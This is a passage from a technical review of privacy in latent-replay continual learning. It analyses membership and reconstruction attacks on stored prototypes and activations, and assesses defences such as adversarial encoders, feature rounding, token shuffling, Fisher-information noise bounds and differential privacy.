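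Salami and colleagues describe the framework as strongly resistant to these attacks and stress that the attacker missed at least 70% of the members on ImageNet-A. But random guessing would find only 1% of members at the same false positive rate. For a medical dataset, identifying more than a fifth of the patients with so few false positives would be a serious leak.

A simple calculation explains why the number of examples matters. Suppose an attacker knows the general average $\mu$ of the class and measures how far a candidate $z$ and the prototype $m$ deviate from it in the same direction, using the score $(z-\mu)^\top(m-\mu)$. If the features have $d$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is $\sigma^2 d/n$ for one of the prototype's $n$ members and zero for anyone else. The random variation in a non-member's score is $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}$. The difference between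 members and non-members, measured in units of that variation, is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d/n}{\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

For 768 values, this is about 7.2 with 15 examples and 2.2 with 160. Real features are correlated, so an attacker would separate the groups less well than these figures suggest. But the attacks in the test compared candidates only with the client's prototype and did not subtract the general average. A server that receives prototypes from many clients could estimate that average, subtract it, and probably do better.

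### Many recordings of one person

In face recognition, each class is usually one person, so a class average describes one person even though it combines several photographs. Averaging obscures the details of each photograph but keeps what they have in common, including the person's identity. The average could identify that person better than a single photograph could, because differences in pose and lighting partly cancel out.

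*WiMoT* is a similar case. In one of its tests, the system learns to recognise the gestures of nine users, one user at a time, and stores a separate mean and covariance for each gesture by each user. These statistics may hide the details of any single recording, but they describe how one identified person makes the gesture. They reveal less about each recording than replay would, but the system calculates them from every training recording and keeps them for as long as it is in use, whereas the replay methods it was compared with kept less than a tenth of the recordings.

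The same issue arises in the blood-cell study by Kumari and colleagues, who call their replay "privacy-preserving" because it stores no raw images. Their smallest dataset has 592 training images, so each of the ten cluster centres averages about 59 cells. But all the cells in the original collection came from six patients, so each centre represents at most six people and perhaps only one. Clusters also vary in size, and a few unusual cells could form their own cluster. An image of a blood cell reveals less than one of a face, so the practical risk may be small, but a hospital using this method for scans would need to set a minimum number of patients per centre.

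Counting the people who contributed to an average, instead of the images, would make claims about its privacy much easier to judge. A system could refuse to store an average until enough people had contributed, and avoid releasing a new version after each addition. Adding calibrated noise to the statistics can also limit what an attacker learns by comparing versions.

### Replay from the model itself

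Some continual learning methods keep no buffer or feature statistics and create old inputs from the trained model. They start from noise and search for an image that the model assigns to an old class $y$:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\;\ell\big(g(e(x)),y\big)+\lambda R(x),$$

where $R$ penalises unnatural images. This resembles the white-box search for an image that matches stored activations, but the target is only a class label. The result therefore tends to show typical features of the class instead of a particular training image. Some methods also match the running averages in the model's normalisation layers, which are themselves statistics of the old data.

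Images made from labels alone can differ so much from real ones that replaying them damages what the model has learned. To reduce this difference, *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* fits a Gaussian to the real features of each class and generates images whose features match it. The method stores no old images, but it must keep feature statistics, so the same questions about small classes apply. If a class is a single person, even an image made only from the label could resemble them. One of the attacks on trained models that Wen and colleagues tested produced clearly visible faces.

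ReCL goes further and tries to recover the old training data from the weights. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) introduced it in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*. It relies on a mathematical result about certain networks that continue training after they classify every example correctly. For two classes labelled $y_i=\pm1$ and a network with output $\Phi(\theta;x)$, the weights approach a direction that satisfies

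$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

Only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes have a non-zero $\lambda_i$. For a linear classifier, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\Phi$ is the input $x_i$, so the weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Many sets of examples could give the same sum, but a deep network has far more weights than an image has pixels, and each weight adds an equation that the examples must satisfy. ReCL searches for inputs and values of $\lambda_i$ that satisfy these equations as closely as possible, then mixes the recovered inputs with the next batch of training data.

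This reduced forgetting, which suggests that the weights still held useful information about the old data. Deleting a replay buffer may therefore not delete everything the system learned from it. However, the reduced forgetting does not show that a person could recognise the recovered images, and the mathematical result does not cover every network or training method.

In latent replay, the layers above the replay layer learn from activations, so the same method would first recover activations, which an attacker with the encoder could then try to invert. Records in the buffer may be especially exposed because the system trains on them repeatedly. If the upper part is a single linear layer whose weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent makes each row of weights an exact weighted sum of the feature vectors it was trained on. That sum hides individuals much as an average does when there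 are thousands of examples, but if there are only a few, an attacker may learn nearly as much from the weights as from the deleted buffer.

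## Do defences that alter the features withstand new attacks?

Most of these defences protect less than their first tests suggested. Altering the features can make reconstructions clearly worse for a small loss of accuracy, but later attacks often recover much of what earlier ones missed. The tests described here used features that a device sends to a server or that one model passes to another, so any conclusion about latent replay is an inference.

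### Training against a simulated attacker

A defender can train the encoder and a decoder as opponents. The decoder learns to reconstruct images from the features. The encoder learns to make those reconstructions fail while still giving the classifier what it needs. With $f$ for the decoder and $d$ for the distance between an image and its reconstruction, the objective is

$$\min_{e,g}\Big[\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(g(e(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,\min_f\,\mathbb{E}\,d\big(x,f(e(x))\big)\Big].$$

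The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second rewards the encoder if even the best decoder makes large errors, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that reward.

*DeepObfuscator* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to celebrity photographs, so that a server could tell whether a person was smiling but learn little else. It measured similarity with MS-SSIM, SSIM computed at several resolutions, and added a term that pulled the reconstructions towards random noise. A second simulated attacker tried to infer gender from the features.

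The defence lowered the MS-SSIM of reconstructions from 0.9458 to 0.3175 and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Three newly trained decoders with other architectures reconstructed the images no better. When 40 people tried to match reconstructions to one of four photographs, they were right 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The encoder had to train against both simulated attackers. When it trained only against the decoder, the reconstructions looked unrecognisable, but a classifier could still detect gender in them with 93.7% accuracy.

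The weak point of this approach is the search for the best decoder. In practice, the encoder trains against a single network that has had limited time to learn, and the encoder can defeat that network without discarding any information. Suppose the encoder passes on a pixel's value $x$ unchanged and the decoder has learned to copy it. If the encoder switches to $1-x$, the decoder turns black pixels white and its error rises sharply. But a new decoder can recover every pixel exactly by learning to subtract the value it receives from 1.

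Retraining the decoder exposes simple tricks like this one, but it may not expose harder ones. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, showed that an ordinary decoder can miss a lot of information even when it trains on the protected features. Their attacker can query the protected encoder and has images similar to the private ones:

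1. Train an ordinary, unprotected classifier on those images. Its encoder shows what clean features look like.
2. Run each image through both encoders to get a pair of protected and clean features.
3. Train a network, called a distiller, to turn the protected features into the clean ones.
4. Train a decoder to reconstruct images from the distiller's output, alternating with the previous step.

The table shows the SSIM of reconstructed faces when an adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplied the features. Higher values mean closer reconstructions.

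| Features from | Unprotected, ordinary decoder | Protected, ordinary decoder | Protected, with distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| second block | 0.785 | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| third block | 0.698 | 0.331 | 0.452 |
| fourth block | 0.625 | 0.369 | 0.417 |
| pooled vector | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.420 |
| first fully connected layer | 0.452 | 0.399 | 0.397 |

The distiller helps because clean features are easier to learn to predict than pixels, although it adds no information about the private image. With the ordinary decoder, the protected second block seemed to reveal less than the pooled vector, but with the new attack it seemed to reveal more. At the deepest layers, the new attack did hardly better than the ordinary decoder, and the scores there may reflect little more than the layout that all these face photographs share.

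The same attack weakened two random defences at the second block. It raised the SSIM from 0.289 to 0.500 for added noise and from 0.416 to 0.591 for randomly zeroed features.

Stronger adversarial training improved protection but lowered accuracy. At the first block of a CIFAR-10 classifier, a weight of $\lambda=1$ gave 83.1% accuracy and no protection. Raising the weight to $\lambda=5$ reduced the SSIM of the new attack's reconstructions to 0.490 and accuracy to 76.5%.

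### TrustCLIP and its choice of attackers

*TrustCLIP* applies adversarial training to a frozen CLIP encoder. It leaves the encoder alone and adds a small network $P(z)=z+q(z)$ that alters its features. The correction $q$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original features. With $h$ for the classifier and $G$ for an image generator that accepts CLIP features, the objective is

$$\min_{q,h}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(h(P(z)),y\big)-\lambda\,d\big(x,G(P(z))\big)\Big].$$

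The generator stays fixed during training, which keeps training stable but makes it easier for the altered features to defeat that one generator. *TrustCLIP* therefore trains a new copy of the attack on the protected features, and also tests a plain convolutional decoder that played no part in training the defence.

The test used photographs of scenes. Accuracy was 83.4% with the original features and 82.8% with the protected ones. DreamSim is a learned distance between images, so lower values mean closer reconstructions.

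| Attack | Features | PSNR | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | original | 13.58 dB | 0.22 |
| Image generator, fixed | protected | 10.62 dB | 0.80 |
| Image generator, retrained | protected | 11.04 dB | 0.80 |
| Plain decoder | original | 14.40 dB | 0.36 |
| Plain decoder | protected | 13.77 dB | 0.45 |

On protected features, the plain decoder's reconstructions were closer to the original inputs than the retrained generator's by both measures. Their PSNR was only 0.6 dB lower than on unprotected features. The defence therefore protects much less than the generator's results suggest, although *TrustCLIP* counts the decoder's result as another failed attack.

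The generator was also a fairly weak attack. On the original features, its reconstructions had an LPIPS distance of 0.522, whereas DRAG reached 0.186 from the last layer of CLIP. The photographs and CLIP versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to test the defence against DRAG too.

*TrustCLIP* also argues that its projection leaves less information for every attack, because processing cannot add information to the features. That principle guarantees only that the protected features contain no more information than the originals, so they could contain just as much. If $q(z)$ were $z/2$, for example, the protected features would be $1.5z$, and an attacker could recover the originals by dividing by 1.5. The learned correction is far more complex and may well discard information, but measuring how much requires strong attacks.

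Learned changes to the features preserve accuracy much better than random ones. Random noise that moved the features just as far reduced accuracy to 12.5%.

### Training for higher conditional entropy

Xia and colleagues turned their bound on reconstruction error into a training loss that increases the uncertainty the features leave about the input. They add Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_p$ to the features and describe the features as a set of clusters. Cluster $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of the examples and has covariance $\Sigma_j$. The extra loss is

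$$\mathcal L_C=\sum_j\pi_j\left(-\log\pi_j+\frac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_j+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right),$$

where the bars denote determinants. The second part is small when the features in a cluster vary little compared with the noise. For a single value, a cluster whose standard deviation is three times that of the noise contributes $\tfrac12\ln 10\approx1.15$, while one with the same standard deviation as the noise contributes $\tfrac12\ln 2\approx0.35$. Training therefore pulls the features in each cluster together until the noise hides most of the differences between them.

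The full objective is $\mathcal L_D+\lambda\mathcal L_C$, where $\mathcal L_D$ is the loss of an existing defence. Xia and colleagues combined their method with seven such defences. The table shows the one that gave the highest reconstruction error, which mixes noise and adversarial training. The attacker trained a decoder with full access to the encoder and its training images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 error | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub error |
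|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 0.0014 | 86.69% | 0.0011 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 87.78% | 0.0336 | 80.14% | 0.0155 |
| The same with the entropy loss | 87.62% | 0.0355 | 80.33% | 0.0211 |

The error is the mean squared error on test images. FaceScrub is a dataset of faces, and the classifier has to recognise the person. Privacy is harder to achieve here because the classifier needs the same information that the defence should hide. The combined defence lowered accuracy by more than six points on this dataset.

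Most of the protection came from the existing defence. Averaged over all seven defences, adding the entropy loss raised the decoder's error on test images by 12.9% on CIFAR-10 and 40.1% on FaceScrub. These increases lower the PSNR by only about 0.5 and 1.5 dB, which would not make a recognisable face anonymous. The entropy loss is still useful because it hardly changes accuracy.

Xia and colleagues' attacks included a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, but not a pretrained diffusion model. The squared error they report could also understate how much a diffusion model would reveal.

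### Removing channels

A feature map has many channels, each recording one learned feature at every position. DISCO, a defence from 2021, removes selected channels to hide sensitive information and keeps the rest for the task. A classifier may fail to read a private attribute from the remaining channels even if the information is still there.

In *Privacy Safe Representation Learning via Frequency Filtering Encoder*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2022) used DISCO to hide gender in photographs of faces. A new classifier trained on the protected features was right 61.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 57.4% from guessing. But when they trained a decoder on the same features and showed its reconstructions to 30 people, the viewers identified the gender more than 90% of the time. The task was easier because the test used only photographs whose gender an ordinary classifier had recognised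 correctly. Still, the decoder had no other source for each person's gender, so the features must have contained it.

Jeong and colleagues propose a different defence. An encoder turns the face into another image, and a filter removes everything from that image except its coarsest variations in colour. The encoder has to use those variations to record whether the person is smiling. The system detected smiles with 93.3% accuracy, matching a classifier given the original photographs. People who looked at its reconstructions guessed the gender correctly only 45.8% of the time. Strong protection is apparently possible with little loss of accuracy if the system only needs to answer one simple question, but a continual learner has to answer new questions over time.

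Perera and colleagues tested DISCO on ConvNeXt against current attacks, all trained on the protected features. They also tested JPEG compression of the features at a very low quality setting. The object score in the table measures how well a segmentation model finds and outlines objects in the reconstructions.

| Features | Accuracy of ConvNeXt | LPIPS, newest attack | Object score, newest attack | Object score, simpler attack |
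|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.4% | 0.171 | 65.9% | 11.7% |
| DISCO | 84.4% | 0.227 | 60.2% | 4.8% |
| Heavy JPEG | 85.6% | 0.353 | 37.7% | 3.3% |

DISCO lowered accuracy by two points and hardly hindered the newest attack. It seems to remove more than half of the recognisable objects when tested with the simpler attack, but the newest attack shows that it removes less than a tenth. JPEG compression, which was not designed as a privacy defence, protected the images considerably better and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Reconstructions from the compressed features still contained many recognisable objects.

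### Rounding the features

JPEG compression works partly by rounding, and latent replay systems may already round their activations to save space. With four evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, for example, 0.30 and 0.40 become 0.33, which erases the difference between them. How much rounding hides depends on how the system chooses the levels.

*Quantized-TinyLLaVA* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of rounding the image features in a model that answers questions about pictures. One of the two main methods, RD-FSQ, limits extreme values, rescales the features and rounds them to evenly spaced levels. The other, adapted from QLoRA, rescales each small block of features separately and stores each block's scale. Using two bits per number instead of 16 lowered the model's average score on five benchmarks from 53.9 to 52.7 with RD-FSQ and to 53.5 with the QLoRA method.

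The team then trained a decoder on each kind of feature. Reconstructions from the QLoRA features showed about as much fine detail as those from the original features, while those from the RD-FSQ features were heavily blurred. This may be because QLoRA's extra scaling information preserves detail. At two bits per number, that information made the transmitted data about a third larger than with RD-FSQ.

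This is weak evidence that RD-FSQ protects privacy, because it consists of the decoders' training losses and one example photograph. A generative attack could reconstruct images better. The features of one image consist of 933,120 numbers, which take up about 233 kilobytes at two bits each, more than enough to store a good JPEG of a 384 by 384 pixel image, the size used in the test.

### Shuffling and dropping tokens

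A defender can shuffle a vision transformer's tokens, the vectors that represent the patches of an image, before sending or storing them. The later layers still work, because the encoder adds information about a patch's position to its token at the start. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, show that an attacker can use the same information to put the tokens back in order:

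1. Train a network to predict each token's original position, using images that the attacker has encoded and shuffled.
2. Place the stolen tokens in a grid according to those predictions.
3. If the defender has removed tokens, use a second network to fill the gaps from the remaining ones.
4. Pass the completed grid to an ordinary decoder.

An attacker does not have to search the more than $10^{365}$ possible orders of an image's 196 shuffled patches, because each token's original position can be inferred from the token itself. Shuffling lowered the average SSIM of an ordinary decoder's reconstructions from 0.700 to 0.246. The new attack restored the SSIM almost completely at many depths, so shuffling alone gives almost no protection.

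Dropping tokens does remove information. Dropping 20 after each of the encoder's first four blocks leaves 116 of the 196. Other methods merge similar tokens instead. Leggio and colleagues tested both methods with the settings that best balanced accuracy and privacy at each depth. For an encoder trained to classify images, both made reconstructions much worse at later layers but only moderately worse at earlier ones. For a masked autoencoder, the reconstructions' SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth. This is further evidence that encoders trained to reconstruct images are a poor choice for a private buffer.

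Leggio and colleagues then removed the position information itself. They retrained the encoder's blocks one at a time, so that the unchanged later layers would produce nearly the same outputs as before. Even after they retrained the whole attack on the new features, the SSIM of its reconstructions stayed below 0.4 at every depth of the classification encoder. The defence slightly reduced accuracy.

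They also trained the encoder against a simulated position predictor. After eight blocks of the classification encoder, this lowered the SSIM from 0.355 to 0.211, but accuracy fell from 81.3% to 68.4%. For the masked autoencoder, it lowered the SSIM from 0.501 to 0.377, and accuracy fell by only one point.

Removing position information is the most promising of the token defences, but Leggio and colleagues tested it against a decoder that minimises squared error and has no generative prior. An attacker might also reassemble the picture by checking which patches fit together. Even without the right order, a few tokens might reveal part of a number plate or a line of text. These last two risks are inferences, because the researchers scored only whole reconstructed images.

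### What a fair test requires

A fair test of a defence should assume that the attacker knows how it works and can train on features that it has altered. This is realistic for latent replay, because a thief who copies the device probably gets the defence along with the encoder and the buffer.

Retraining the attack on protected features is only a minimum, since the ordinary decoder that Yang and colleagues improved on had already trained on them. An evaluator should also choose attacks that exploit the particular defence, such as a position predictor for shuffled tokens. They should first check that each attack works well on unprotected features, then try several kinds and judge the defence by the most successful one.

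A learned defence should also be compared with simple alternatives at the same accuracy. It is hard to justify if heavy JPEG compression, or taking the features from a slightly deeper layer, protects the images better. The evaluator should also test directly whether the features reveal attributes and identity, because a blurred reconstruction can still show gender and a feature vector can identify someone without any picture.

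A defence that passes all these tests may still fail against a new attack. In split inference, the operator can then replace the encoder to protect what users send from then on, but a new encoder does not protect features already stored in a replay buffer.

### Using these defences in latent replay

The answers in this table are inferences from how each method works, not results from tests on replay buffers.

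| Defence | Can the operator apply it to activations already stored? | What later classes may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained against an attacker | no, it needs the original inputs | anything the first task did not need |
| *TrustCLIP*'s projection | yes | fine detail, such as text |
| Entropy training | no, it needs the original inputs | differences within the first classes |
| Removing channels | yes | features the first task did not use |
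| Rounding or JPEG | yes | small differences between similar objects |
| Shuffling tokens | yes | little or nothing |
| Dropping tokens | yes | parts of the image |
| Removing position information | no, it needs the original inputs | the layout of the image |

If a defence changes the encoder, the operator has to train the encoder before storing activations from any private examples. Otherwise, the old activations would remain unprotected and would no longer match those from the new encoder. The operator could not encode the old examples again, because latent replay does not keep them. Methods that act on the features can protect an existing buffer, but not copies already stolen or backed up.

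This means the operator has to train the defence on public data or on the first batch, without knowing what data will come later. Li and colleagues found some evidence that protection can carry over to new images. They trained an encoder on one collection of faces and tested it on another, where a new classifier could guess gender with only 53.7% accuracy. Both collections contained faces, however, and it is much less clear whether an encoder trained on photographs would also hide the sensitive information in a chest scan.

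Stored records also have to withstand attacks for much longer, because a thief can keep a copy of the buffer and try each new attack on it. An operator who learns that a defence has failed can only remove more information from the stored activations or delete them, and neither step affects the stolen copy. In Perera and colleagues' results, the newest attack makes most of the objects in DISCO-protected features recognisable, although those features would have looked safe to someone who knew only the simpler attack.

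The conflict with future classes may be the hardest to resolve. All the training objectives above train the encoder to keep what the current task needs and remove the rest. That is reasonable for ordinary classification, but in continual learning the next task may depend on what the encoder removed. If an encoder learns to keep only whether a person is smiling, the upper layers cannot later learn from its features whether the person wears glasses.

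*TrustCLIP* shows a mild form of this problem. When a model answered questions about images using TrustCLIP's protected features, its scores for detecting whether an object is present did not change, but its scores fell by 14.5% for counting and 12.2% for reading text. DreamSim rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, a smaller privacy gain than in the scene test. A more aggressive version raised DreamSim to 0.62 but lowered the score on a broad test of visual reasoning from 33.8 to 27.8.

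Entropy training could cause a similar loss, because it shrinks the differences within each cluster. If one of the first classes is "car", the system may need those differences to learn individual car models later. Ostapenko and colleagues suspected that ordinary training with labels already has this effect, and entropy training would probably strengthen it.

Layers that use altered features often need retraining, which is a burden when a server has to support many devices. In latent replay, those layers keep learning anyway, so they can adapt to the altered features as long as new examples pass through the same defence as stored ones. To find out whether the result is good enough, a researcher would have to train the defence on the first classes only, add the later ones in stages, and attack the final buffer. Measuring accuracy on the first classes alone could miss a loss of accuracy that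 appears only with the later ones.

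## Which protections come with a mathematical guarantee?

Random noise can limit what an attacker learns from a buffer, even with attacks not yet invented. Adding noise to each stored activation can guarantee a minimum average pixel error in reconstructed images, but an attacker may still be able to match a record to a known person. Differential privacy also limits matching, but it usually makes individual records unusable and works best for summaries of many people's data. Encryption, secure hardware and deletion control who can read the data and for how long.

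### Noise on each stored activation

*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) derives a minimum reconstruction error for noisy activations. Suppose the system stores $z'=e(x)+\eta$, where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number. The system has to add the noise before storage, because a thief who finds the exact activations can ignore any noise added later.

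Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of $z'$ responds to a small change in the image. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of that distribution is

$$\log p(z'\mid x)=-\frac{\lVert z'-e(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the rate of change of each activation value with each pixel. Differentiating by $x$ gives $J^\top\eta/\sigma^2$. The Fisher information matrix is the average of this vector multiplied by its own transpose. Since $\mathbb E[\eta\eta^\top]=\sigma^2 I$, the result is

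$$F(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top J .$$

The measure dFIL, short for diagonal Fisher information leakage, averages the diagonal entries of this matrix over the $d$ pixel values, so $\mathrm{dFIL}=\mathrm{Tr}(F)/d$.

A standard result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, then limits every unbiased attack. An attack is unbiased if its reconstructions of an image, averaged over all possible noise, equal the original. The covariance of such reconstructions is at least $F^{-1}$, so

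$$\frac{\mathbb E\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2}{d}\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(F^{-1})}{d}\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}(F)}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{dFIL}} .$$

The second step holds because the average of several reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average.

Suppose an encoder doubles a single pixel value and the system adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.2$. Then $J=2$ and dFIL is $4/0.04=100$, so the mean squared error of the reconstruction is at least 0.01. An attacker who halves the stored value reaches this limit exactly, because halving also reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1.

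With $\sigma=2$, dFIL is 1 and the limit is 1, which is the squared difference between black and white. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2022) describes this setting as nearly perfectly private against an unbiased attacker. But an attacker who ignores the activation and always guesses 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. The limit does not apply to this guess because it is biased.

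### Attackers who know what images look like

An attack with a generative prior is biased too, because it pulls each reconstruction towards the kinds of images the generator produces. The 2023 paper therefore extends the bound to every attack, using an older result called the van Trees inequality:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2}{d}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{dFIL}(x)]+P},\qquad P=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert^2 .$$

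Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of images, and $P$ measures how much the attacker already knows from that distribution. If pixel values follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, then $P=1/\tau^2$.

Suppose the pixel in the example has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so $P=25$. With dFIL at 100, the limit falls from 0.01 to $1/125=0.008$. The best attack gives the halved activation 80% of the weight and the average 20%. With dFIL at 1, the limit is $1/26$, or about 0.038. An attacker without the activation could achieve 0.04 by guessing the average, so stealing the activation hardly helps.

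The bound holds only if the defender knows $P$, and nobody knows it for photographs. If tiny changes can turn a plausible photograph into an implausible one, $P$ may be so large that the bound is almost zero. Maeng and colleagues estimated $P$ from CIFAR-10 images after adding noise to them. When the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, no attack beat the estimated limit. When it was 0.01, an attack beat the limit at a 1/dFIL of about 0.001, probably because the estimate of $P$ was too low. They therefore recommend treating the limit as a guideline when the estimate may be wrong. They did not test attacks that use a diffusion model.

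The extended bound is also an average over images, so the reconstruction error for some records may fall below it. A replay system could calculate dFIL for each record and refuse to store the most exposed ones. Near-duplicates are another risk because Fisher information adds up across copies with independent noise. If the buffer holds four almost identical video frames, each with its own noise, an attacker can combine them, and the unbiased limit falls to about a quarter of its value for one frame.

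### The cost in accuracy

Maeng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that reached 92.70% accuracy without noise. The first three rows of the table show split inference. For the last two, they froze an encoder trained on other images, stored noisy activations of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained the remaining layers on them. This is close to what a private latent replay system would do, although here all the data arrived at once.

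| Setting | Accuracy at 1/dFIL = 10 | Accuracy at 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, noise after the first convolution | 74.44% | 57.97% |
| Inference, noise after block 4 | 91.35% | 84.27% |
| Inference, noise after block 6 | 92.35% | 87.58% |
| Training on activations from block 4, encoder trained on CIFAR-100 | 80.16% | 70.27% |
| The same, encoder trained on a separate fifth of CIFAR-10 | 81.99% | 78.65% |

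Early layers need more noise because their activations respond more strongly to the pixels. The good results also depend on preparing the encoder. The team added a narrow layer that passes on fewer channels, trained the model with noise, and penalised activations that were very sensitive to the pixels relative to their size. Without these steps, accuracy after block 4 at 1/dFIL = 10 was only 22.11%. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth function because the theory requires one. A replay system would have to make all these changes before storing any private records.

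The training results are useful but hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report accuracy for the same frozen encoders without noise. Some of the accuracy loss may come from encoders that did not suit the new data rather than from the noise.

The method also worked on text, but it reduced accuracy more. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 91.04% to about 82–83% with the prepared encoder. An attack on an early layer still recovered most of the words in "it's a charming and often affecting journey" at 1/dFIL = 1, but its output was unrelated to the sentence at 1/dFIL = 10.

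A high reconstruction error does not prevent matching. Suppose an attacker has two candidate images and wants to know which one produced a stored activation. If the encoder responds equally to changes in every direction, the distance between the two exact activations, measured in units of the noise, is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{dFIL}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}.$$

If the pixel values of two 32 by 32 colour images typically differ by 0.3, the squared distance between the images is 3,072 × 0.09, or about 276. At 1/dFIL = 10, their activations are therefore about 5.3 noise standard deviations apart, and the attacker would choose correctly between them about 99.6% of the time. The noise hides each pixel, but an attacker can combine evidence from thousands of pixels, so someone who already has a patient's scan could still find its record.

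### A measure based on entropy

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, use the same Fisher information matrix to estimate how certain an attacker can be. Their measure, FSInfo, is

$$\mathrm{FSInfo}=\frac{1}{2d}\,\mathbb E\big[\ln\det F(x)\big]-\frac12\ln(2\pi e),$$

where a higher value means a larger leak.

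The determinant gives a tighter lower bound on reconstruction error than dFIL when an encoder reveals some pixels much more clearly than others. Suppose two pixels have Fisher information of 100 and 1. An ideal unbiased attack has squared errors of 0.01 and 1, which average 0.505. The lower bound from dFIL is $1/50.5$, or about 0.02, while the bound from the determinant is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, which is closer to 0.505.

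But the determinant can also miss a serious leak. If the activation reveals one pixel almost perfectly and nothing about the other, the determinant is zero and FSInfo indicates no leak. The full determinant is always zero when an activation contains fewer numbers than the image, as a pooled vector usually does. Deng and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of $F$ and reduce the image size, mainly to save computing time, and this usually avoids the problem.

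In tests on two networks, with four split points each, FSInfo correlated at 0.99 with the error of a trained decoder, which makes it promising for choosing a replay layer. However, its theory assumes an unbiased attacker, so it does not guarantee protection against an attacker who uses an image generator. A good score also does not protect a system that stores exact activations, because the calculation assumes they are noisy.

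### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ allows a small exception to the guarantee and should be far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

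Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's scan was used. If we ignore $\delta$, seeing the result can raise that probability to at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 73% for $\varepsilon=1$, 98.2% for $\varepsilon=4$ and 99.97% for $\varepsilon=8$. The guarantee at $\varepsilon=8$ is therefore weak on its own, although real attackers often learn much less than the maximum.

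The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. It also covers anything someone later computes from the result, so a better image generator cannot weaken it. Defences that change the features without a proof have no such guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the result that $A$ releases. If that result is a trained model, the training data may still be fully readable on the server. A hospital could publish a differentially private model but still store an ordinary replay buffer, and the guarantee would not protect the patients if someone stole the buffer.

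### Protecting a record or a summary

Protecting each stored record separately requires enough noise to make any two possible records hard to tell apart. A summary of many records needs much less noise because one record has little effect on it.

Suppose the system shortens every feature vector to a length of at most 1. Replacing one person's vector can then move a single record by up to 2, but it can move the average of $n$ records by only $2/n$. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1, it is enough to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

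$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

to each number, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible movement. The table uses vectors of 768 numbers, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The vectors themselves are at most 1 long.

| Records averaged | Noise in each number | Typical length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 268 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0097 | 0.27 |
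| 10,000 | 0.00097 | 0.027 |

The noise added to each record overwhelms a single record and still exceeds the average of 100 records, but it leaves the average of several thousand mostly intact. Training on many noisy records cancels some of the noise, but still leaves more than adding noise once to the average would. Averaging 1,000 separately protected records leaves noise of about 0.31 in each number, which is 32 times as much.

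Maeng and colleagues measured how much this reduces a neural network's accuracy. They compared differential privacy for each activation with noise chosen by dFIL, with both set to guarantee the same minimum error against an unbiased attacker. At a minimum error of 0.01, accuracy was 33% with differential privacy and 87.52% with dFIL. Even at a minimum error of 0.00001, which would leave images almost perfectly visible, differential privacy reduced accuracy to 64.64%.

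Differential privacy does worse here because it must protect even the most revealing possible record, while dFIL uses the actual images and encoder. The comparison also leaves out differential privacy's protection against matches. An error of 0.01 is only 20 dB, about the pixel accuracy at which Perera and colleagues' reconstructions usually still showed the main subject. The 87.52% result therefore does not show that individual records can be both useful and safely unrecognisable.

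### Private generators and class sums

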